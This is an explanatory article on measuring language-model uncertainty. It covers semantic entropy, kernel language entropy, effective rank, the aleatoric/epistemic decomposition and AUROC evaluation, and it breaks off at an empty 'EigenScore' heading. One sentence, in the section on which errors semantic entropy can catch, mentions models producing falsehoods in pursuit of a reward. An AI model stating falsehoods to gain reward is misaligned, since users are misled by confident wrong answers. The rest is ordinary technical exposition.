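# Measuring a language model's uncertainty within one response and across sampled responses

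## What can be measured within one response and across several

Uncertainty quantification assigns a model's output a number that shows how far a user should trust it. Users of large language models need this number because the models hallucinate, producing fluent, plausible answers that are false. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by a person who probably does not exist. The model named a book. When asked how confident it was, it apologized and named a different one just as firmly. The wording of such answers gives readers little warning that they may be false, so researchers look for other signs of uncertainty.

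Researchers measure a language model's uncertainty mainly from the quantities it computes while writing a single response and from the spread among several responses to the same prompt. Most experiments that compare the two use open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most ask short factual questions. Results may differ for larger models and longer texts.

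### How a model produces a response

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the process, each layer adds two updates to the vector at each position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

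$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}$$

The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of that token at layer $\ell$. Llama-2-7B, a common test model in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so even a ten-token answer produces 320 hidden states to examine.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the current position into one score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

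$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the token with the highest score. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 1$, 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.62 and 0.38 at $T = 2$. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

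Apart from small numerical effects, the only random step in this process is drawing each token. The hidden states of the prompt are therefore the same in every sample. Two samples are identical until different tokens are drawn, and after that their hidden states differ too.

In a strict sense, this makes sampling unnecessary. Liang and colleagues show that each quantity in the chain determines the next: the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and those determine the distribution over meanings, given a rule for when two answers mean the same. Each step also loses information. Rescaling a hidden state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and "10 cents" and "$0.10" are counted as one meaning. But computing the exact distribution over finished answers from the prompt's hidden states requires running the model to the end of every possible continuation. Sampling approximates this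 by running the model a few times. A method that uses only hidden states has to find a shortcut, and Liang and colleagues distinguish the information an observation contains from the information a given estimator can use.

### How many responses, and which quantity

Uncertainty methods of this kind differ in how many responses they use and which quantity they take from them: hidden states, token probabilities or meaning. Authors often call methods "internal" or "external", but these labels don't separate the number of responses from the quantity measured. Methods exist for every combination of the two, and the survey by Liang and colleagues includes examples of most. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) gives a clear example of averaging token probabilities over several responses.

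| | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden states** | SAPLMA: a small classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether a statement is true | INSIDE: the spread of the responses' hidden states, from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix |
| **Token probabilities** | Perplexity: how improbable the response's tokens were, on average | Sampled entropy, as in Malinin and Gales |
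| **Meaning** | Verbalized confidence: the model writes "90% confident" | Semantic entropy: the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning |

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one outcome is certain.

In the row for token probabilities, the two columns hold almost the same thing. The perplexity of a response with $L$ tokens is $\exp(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \ln p_l)$. Malinin and Gales estimate entropy by drawing $S$ responses and averaging their length-adjusted log-probabilities:

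$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L_s}\ln p(y_s \mid x)$$

With $S = 1$ this is just the logarithm of the perplexity of one sampled response, and further samples make the estimate less noisy. They also give a version that averages the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each position, instead of using only the probability of the token drawn. It takes in the tokens that the model might have chosen and did not, which can make it steadier when samples are few. (Malinin and Gales worked on translation and speech recognition, with several models combined, but the formulas apply to a single language model as well.)

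In the rest of the grid, sampling a second response changes what can be measured. Given ten responses, a method can compute the covariance of their hidden states. With a single response, it can use only the pattern of hidden states across layers and tokens, and most methods that do so train a probe, a small classifier that maps hidden states to a label. A single answer also has only one meaning, so the only measure available at the level of meaning is the model's stated confidence.

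Single-response and multi-response methods also have different practical requirements. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) distinguishes single-pass methods, which run the model once, from consensus-based methods, which compare several outputs. It lists most consensus-based methods as black-box, because they need only the text of the responses, and the single-pass methods as white-box, because they need access to the model's computation. INSIDE needs both several samples and the hidden states of each.

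Some authors use "internal" and "external" in an entirely different sense. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "internally" to refer to the representations of a single response and "externally" to refer to different responses. Yet it also describes INSIDE, which cannot run on a single response, as a measure of internal uncertainty. The paper's own method, effective rank, counts roughly how many distinct directions a set of hidden states spans. In its main experiments the set comes from ten sampled answers, so the method belongs with INSIDE among those that use several responses.

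Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, call uncertainty external when the user's query is ambiguous and internal when the model lacks knowledge. Their example of external uncertainty is "Who played Spiderman?", which has no single answer until the user names a film. They detect external uncertainty by having a language model write variations of the query, and internal uncertainty by sampling several responses. In both cases a separate model turns the texts into vectors, and the score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors enclose. Li and colleagues thus measure internal uncertainty without reading the answering model's hidden states, using a method that Wang and colleagues would call external.

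A single-response signal is any score computed from one response, usually from its hidden states or token probabilities. Cross-response variation is how much several responses to one prompt differ, in meaning or in hidden states. Neither term implies anything about the cause of the uncertainty, which other terms describe.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the causes with a pair of examples. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and more data about the coin will not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles it. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric: it remains with full knowledge. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic: it comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better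 model could remove it. For language models, Shorinwa and colleagues offer tomorrow's temperature as an aleatoric case, and the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 as an epistemic one. (GPT-4o mini answered 6; the digit is 5.)

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what is held fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a learner sees one feature of each item but separate cleanly when it also sees a second. The second feature removes uncertainty that no amount of data on the first could. Similarly, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that an underspecified question looks irreducibly uncertain only until the model asks the user what they meant.

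To put numbers on the distinction, statisticians treat the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain too. Training data rarely single out one setting of the parameters, so they work with a probability distribution over the settings that fit. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derive two decompositions from this idea. The one by entropy is

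$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the expected conditional entropy: fix a parameter setting, compute the entropy of its predictions, and average over settings. The epistemic term is the mutual information between answer and parameters, that is, how much learning the right setting would tell one about the answer. It is large when plausible settings disagree. With a finite collection of models it is approximately the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies, the form given in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). The decomposition by variance follows the same logic:

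$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\, \mathbb{E}(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Depeweg and colleagues wrote this for numerical predictions. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how to apply it to categorical answers, one category at a time, by coding the answer as 1 if it falls in that category and 0 otherwise.

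The question about "kichwa" illustrates how the terms behave. In this example, "head" and "tail" are the only possible answers, and there are two equally likely parameter settings. The variance columns treat "head" as 1 and "tail" as 0.

| Probability of "head" under each setting | Total entropy | Aleatoric (entropy) | Epistemic (entropy) | Aleatoric (variance) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
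| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total entropy is always $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. When each setting is certain of a different answer, neither has any entropy, and the whole total is epistemic. When both settings give 50/50, knowing which is right would not reduce the uncertainty, and the whole total is aleatoric. The total alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. In the mixed row, the epistemic share is 53 percent in the entropy decomposition and 64 percent in the variance decomposition.

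Usually only one parameter setting of a language model is available. Samples from it can be used to estimate the entropy of that setting's predictions, but not its disagreement with other settings. In the "1 and 0" row, all samples from the one available model agree, although epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. In the "0.5 and 0.5" row, the samples split evenly, although there is no epistemic uncertainty. Under the formula, variation across responses from a fixed model therefore counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

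That reading is too strict, because a single trained model can also spread its probability when it lacks knowledge. Training penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, so a model that has seen little Swahili can reduce its expected loss by putting about half its probability on each meaning. Its samples will then vary because it doesn't know the meaning, but they would vary in the same way if it were predicting a coin flip. Experiments are needed to find out whether the hidden states differ between these two cases, because the formula does not settle it. The formula is also hard to apply directly. It needs a distribution over parameters, and as Liang and colleagues note, the parameters of large language models are too many, and often too inaccessible, for the usual approximations.

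Researchers also disagree about whether mutual information should be called epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues consider the case in the "1 and 0" row. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible, since only two do. Under the second definition, it is highest for a learner that considers every probability of "head" from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Mutual information gives that learner only $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.193, compared with 0.693 for the two opposed settings. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes this objection in its list of mutual information's faults: complete ignorance does not maximize it.

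Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be hard to measure separately in practice, even where theory separates them. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, including one with an ensemble of image classifiers, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so an input that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

Some authors use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in ways that match neither decomposition. Wang and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of the language model, which places it in the sampling procedure rather than the question. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies an error as epistemic if the model reasoned confidently and as aleatoric if it hedged. By that rule, an error in which the model writes "I don't have enough information" is aleatoric, which is close to the reverse of the standard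 meaning.

### What AUROC rewards

Most papers in this field judge an uncertainty score by how well it picks out wrong answers, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) states as a formula. Let $W$ be the set of wrong answers, $R$ the set of right ones, and $u$ the uncertainty score:

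$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in R} \mathbf{1}(u_i > u_j)$$

AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a random right one. If a model gives two wrong answers, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers, with scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than two, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A tie normally counts as half a point. Ties matter for scores built from a handful of samples, because many questions get exactly the same value.

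AUROC measures only how well the scores rank wrong answers against correct ones. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong 30 percent of the time. The result also depends on how a paper defines a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, reaches 0.5, while Li and colleagues require only 0.3. An answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.4 is therefore a hallucination in the first paper but correct in the second, so a difference of a point or two between AUROC values from different papers means little.

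According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), most work on uncertainty in language models aims at epistemic uncertainty, usually without saying so, and then evaluates how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. Of the 159 papers Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test scores against correctness, and only three test whether a score detects an underspecified question.

A prediction can be wrong when epistemic uncertainty is low and correct when it is high. A score that measured epistemic uncertainty perfectly would be zero for every prediction of a fair coin flip, because there is no knowledge to be missing, yet half the predictions would be wrong. Since every correct prediction would have the same score as every wrong one, the AUROC would be 0.5. A model can also assign such high probability to a false answer that all its samples repeat it, and the error then shows no visible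 epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

Ambiguity produces the opposite mismatch, high uncertainty without an error. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, take an example from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that often have more than one valid answer: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable. A model that splits its probability between them looks uncertain, but either answer is correct. An uncertainty score that reflects this split therefore has a lower AUROC for predicting errors, even though the uncertainty is real. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones.

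## Semantic entropy: how much sampled answers differ in meaning

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might put a probability of 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, even though 0.9 of the probability is on Paris. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use this example to introduce semantic entropy, which adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Paris then has 0.9 and London 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

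### From sampled answers to a score

The method starts by sampling several answers to one question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten at temperature 1. They draw one more at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer, and grade only that one as right or wrong. The score therefore applies to the model and question together, whichever answer the user received.

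A second model then sorts the ten answers into groups. One statement entails another if the second follows from the first, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups. The second model receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone makes no claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small classifier trained to recognize entailment, while Farquhar and colleagues mostly prompted GPT-3.5. To save comparisons, the procedure checks each new answer against only the first member of every existing group. This is safe if any two answers that match a third also match each other, but an imperfect classifier doesn't guarantee that, so the order of the answers can affect the groups.

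The last step computes the entropy over the groups $C_1, C_2, \dots$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

In the probability-weighted version, each group's share comes from the probabilities of its answers:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues adjust $p(s \mid x)$ for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. These adjusted values can add up to more than 1, which is why the formula divides by their total. The counting version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, ignores the probabilities and uses the fraction of the $M$ samples that fall in each group:

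$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The counting version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10$, about 2.30, if all ten differed. For the weighted version, suppose the adjusted probability is 0.5 for each answer in the largest group, 0.3 for each in the middle group, and 0.1 for the single answer. The groups then total 3.0, 0.9 and 0.1, their shares are 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.64.

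The counting version needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when the model's probabilities are unavailable. However, its scores are coarse, since ten samples can produce at most 42 different values. In practice the two versions perform about equally well. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), their AUROCs on Falcon-7B-Instruct differed by at most 0.013 on each of five datasets. AUROC varied far more between datasets, from 0.665 on SQuAD to 0.831 on BioASQ for the weighted version.

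Papers also rescale the score in incompatible ways. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) divides it by the logarithm of the number of groups found, which turns 0.90 into 0.82. Under the second rule, an even split between two answers gets the maximum score of 1, the same as ten answers that all differ.

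### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on two sets of about 8,000 questions. TriviaQA questions require facts from memory, and CoQA questions are about a passage in the prompt. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than ordinary entropy, word overlap between samples, and P(True). P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether one of them is true. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

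The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave single-sentence answers to 400 test questions from each of five datasets (trivia, Wikipedia facts, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic). GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy.

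A fourth method used a probe to predict from the model's final hidden state whether the answer would be correct, and it reached 0.687. This was an early comparison of cross-response variation with a single-response signal. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. It was a simple logistic regression trained on only 400 questions per dataset, so the gap of 0.10 doesn't show how much information the hidden states contain.

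Farquhar and colleagues extended the method to longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. Resampled versions of a sentence might cover different topics, such as the person's family and their profession, so the researchers had a model split each biography into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and this score separated them from the true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

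### What the score estimates, and which errors it can catch

Semantic entropy estimates how much one fixed model's answers vary in meaning. The entropy decomposition counts this variation as aleatoric uncertainty, so *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats "semantic entropy" as another name for aleatoric semantic uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, yet they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. Missing knowledge can also make a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so we cannot tell the cause from a score of 0.90.

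Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Confabulations don't include answers that are consistently wrong because the training data were wrong, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. If every sample repeats the same mistake, semantic entropy is zero.

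The AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless counts every kind of error, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle detect other kinds too. This argument is weaker if the probe detects those other errors poorly. Lucky guesses also lower the AUROC. When the best answer about sotorasib happens to be right, a high semantic entropy counts against the method, even though the answer was arbitrary.

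### Temperature and grouping

The score depends on the sampling temperature as well as the model. Suppose a model's answers are single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The exact entropy is then 0.90 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.04 at 2. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many poor answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found the method not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

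Even if AUROC stays the same, such shifts change which answers a fixed cutoff flags. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025), mean semantic entropy on SQuAD rose from 0.41 to 1.53 when the researchers switched to a decoding method that explores several lines of reasoning. A cutoff of 1 would have a very different effect after the switch.

Grouping errors matter because there are so few samples. If the second model wrongly splits one answer off from the group of six, the groups become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the score rises from 0.90 to 1.17. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's decisions by hand and found that 92.7 percent were correct on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit in which a larger DeBERTa model was 94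 percent accurate. In most of its mistakes, the model separated answers that admitted ignorance in different words.

Sometimes no grouping is clearly right. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping model put these answers in separate groups, so the response was wrongly classified as a confabulation. The reference answer gave only the year, but the two answers do differ for someone who needs the exact day.

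### Graded similarity

All-or-nothing grouping also ignores how far apart two groups are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method replaces the groups with a matrix $K$ that holds a similarity for every pair of answers, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, a quantity from quantum physics that equals the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

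$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the matrix has $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the diagonal and $\tfrac{s}{2}$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are $\tfrac{1+s}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1-s}{2}$. The score is 0.69 for unrelated answers ($s = 0$), the same as for two separate groups, and 0 for identical ones ($s = 1$). At $s = 0.5$ the score is 0.56, whereas semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 for two equally weighted answers.

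Nikitin and colleagues build the matrix by running the entailment model on each pair of answers in both directions, counting entailment as 1, a neutral verdict as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. They treat the results as links in a network and let similarity spread along them, so that two answers can count as related through a third. They also prove that kernel language entropy generalizes semantic entropy. For any grouping of the answers, there is a matrix, with one block for each group and zeros elsewhere, that gives exactly the semantic entropy.

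Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy in most comparisons across 60 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ. P(True) also beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets with that model. This fits a remark in the *Nature* study that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

### Too few samples, and answers never sampled

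Ten samples usually miss some of the meanings a model could produce. If a model has ten equally likely answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples include only about 6.5 of those answers on average, so the entropy calculated from counts is too low. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) shows this effect in programs that GPT-4o wrote for 175 competition problems. Measured semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then increased more slowly.

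McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. Meanings that appear only once suggest that others remain unseen. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples have a meaning that no other sample shares, the estimated probability of the meanings already seen is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$. The corrected entropy shrinks each group's share $\hat{p}_i$ by this factor and gives extra weight to groups that a sample could easily have missed:

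$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, $\hat{C}$ is 0.9 and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues refined the correction with graded entailment scores and compared ten-sample estimates with the entropy from 100 samples. On BioASQ, their version cut the mean squared error by more than half for all five models tested, which had 3.8 to 12 billion parameters.

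Other researchers have tried to improve estimates from small samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that needed 41 percent fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which extends the ecological approach, finds that most of the gains come when samples are fewest.

Token probabilities can measure more directly what the samples missed. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers and subtract the total from 1. In their example, the question is where the Sistine Chapel is, and the sampled answers are "vatican" and "vatican city". The model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The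 two answers therefore have probabilities 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for all the answers that weren't sampled. If the grouping model puts both answers in one group, semantic entropy is 0, because the weighted formula rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to 1, which discards the missing 0.2.

The calculation has to include the probability of stopping. Without it, "vatican" would get 0.8, which already includes the probability of "vatican city". Length-adjusted values also cause problems because they are no longer true probabilities.

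Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the unseen probability by itself as an uncertainty score, using Falcon-40B-Instruct and 500 TriviaQA questions. It predicted errors about as well as ordinary entropy. Its performance held up even with a single sample, where semantic entropy is always 0 and so can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As they acknowledge, the score ignores how probability is divided among the answers that did appear. It also counts unseen wordings as well as unseen meanings, so a long answer can leave most of the probability unobserved even when every likely continuation means the same thing.

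### Semantic entropy in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that many earlier papers used to mark answers, agreed poorly with human judgments, and then retested several methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the prompt contained no example answers, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC on both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives averages over three question-answering datasets.

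| Score | Responses used | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Sampled entropy, length-adjusted | Ten | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore (the score used in INSIDE) | Ten | 0.686 | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.645 |

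Perplexity overtook semantic entropy on Llama once the prompt included five example answers. The examples standardize the wording of the model's answers, which probably removes much of the variation in phrasing that semantic entropy was designed to ignore. The same study found that simple statistics of answer length could rival semantic entropy, so such scores may partly reflect a difference in length between right and wrong answers.

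Methods that use graded similarity now tend to rank above semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues compared ten methods and placed kernel language entropy and two estimates of the number of distinct meanings above semantic entropy. One of those estimates, EigV, derives a continuous count from pairwise entailment scores. EigV and Deg, which measures the average dissimilarity between answers, also ranked highest in the comparison by Ou and colleagues. Their ranking combines seven measures, including calibration, so a high rank doesn't imply a large lead in AUROC. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, semantic entropy, EigV and Deg all had an AUROC of about 0.70, and perplexity had 0.71.

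*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. It scored each method by how much accuracy improved as the most uncertain answers were discarded, where 0 is equivalent to discarding at random and 1 to discarding in a perfect order. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy ranked sixth, with a score of 0.589. Semantic density, another method that compares samples by meaning, ranked first with 0.644, and the average entropy of the next-token distributions in one response scored 0.593. On questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy ranked first but scored only 0.429.

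*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) found that an even simpler single-response score, the negative log-probability of the greedy answer without length adjustment, outperformed methods that sample answers and group them by meaning. The 2025 review that rescales entropy by the number of groups tested models including GPT-5.2 on open-ended questions and found that no family of methods was best at both ranking and calibration.

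## Effective rank: the argument for measuring both within and across responses

Semantic entropy needs a second model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. A method can instead compare the hidden states that the answering model has already computed for each answer. Wang and colleagues do this with effective rank in a paper from October 2025. They also argue that a good measure has to use information from both within a response and across several responses, because the randomness of sampling hides missing knowledge within any single one. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, and their proofs leave out steps that the broader claim needs.

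### From hidden states to effective rank

The method samples $m_1$ responses to a question and takes the hidden state of each response's last token at $m_2$ layers. These $m_1 \times m_2$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $A$. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, then finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value $\sigma_i$, which is large if the columns point strongly along that direction. The last step turns the singular values into shares and exponentiates the entropy of the shares:

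$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Exponentiating converts entropy into a count. Four equal shares have an entropy of $\ln 4$, so their effective rank is 4.

Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products:

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

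Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values are 1.265 and 0.632. Their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy is 0.637, and the effective rank is about 1.89. Two identical vectors would give 1, and two perpendicular ones 2. Wang and colleagues prove that the effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, and that the two are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are the same size.

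One example is the question "September 9, 1969 saw what made an official language of Canada?" Llama-2-7b-chat mostly answered "french", but it also answered "Quebec" three times and "constitution" once. The matrix had three non-zero singular values, 60.3, 41.6 and 24.3, and an effective rank of 2.82. For a question about the symptoms of IFAP syndrome, a rare disease, nearly every sample from a model in the same family gave a different list, and the effective rank was 7.80.

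Effective rank gives rare answers more weight than semantic entropy does. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, with identical vectors inside each group and perpendicular vectors between groups. The Canadian example matches this case almost exactly. The singular values are proportional to $\sqrt{6}$, $\sqrt{3}$ and 1, and the effective rank is 2.82. Semantic entropy for the same groups is 0.90, which corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely answers. Effective rank is higher because the square roots make the group sizes less unequal. If the method squared the singular values before dividing each by their total, the entropy would equal kernel language entropy with cosine similarity, provided that all the vectors had the same length.

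Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers. But it also depends on wording. When asked whom the temple of Vesta was built for, Mistral-7B sometimes answered "Vesta" and sometimes "the goddess vesta", and the effective rank was 1.71.

Samples with the same text have the same hidden states because the model has processed the same tokens. So when the method uses one layer, there can't be more non-zero singular values than distinct wordings. For answers of one to three words, the score depends on which wordings appeared, how often, and how far apart their hidden states are.

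### EigenScore

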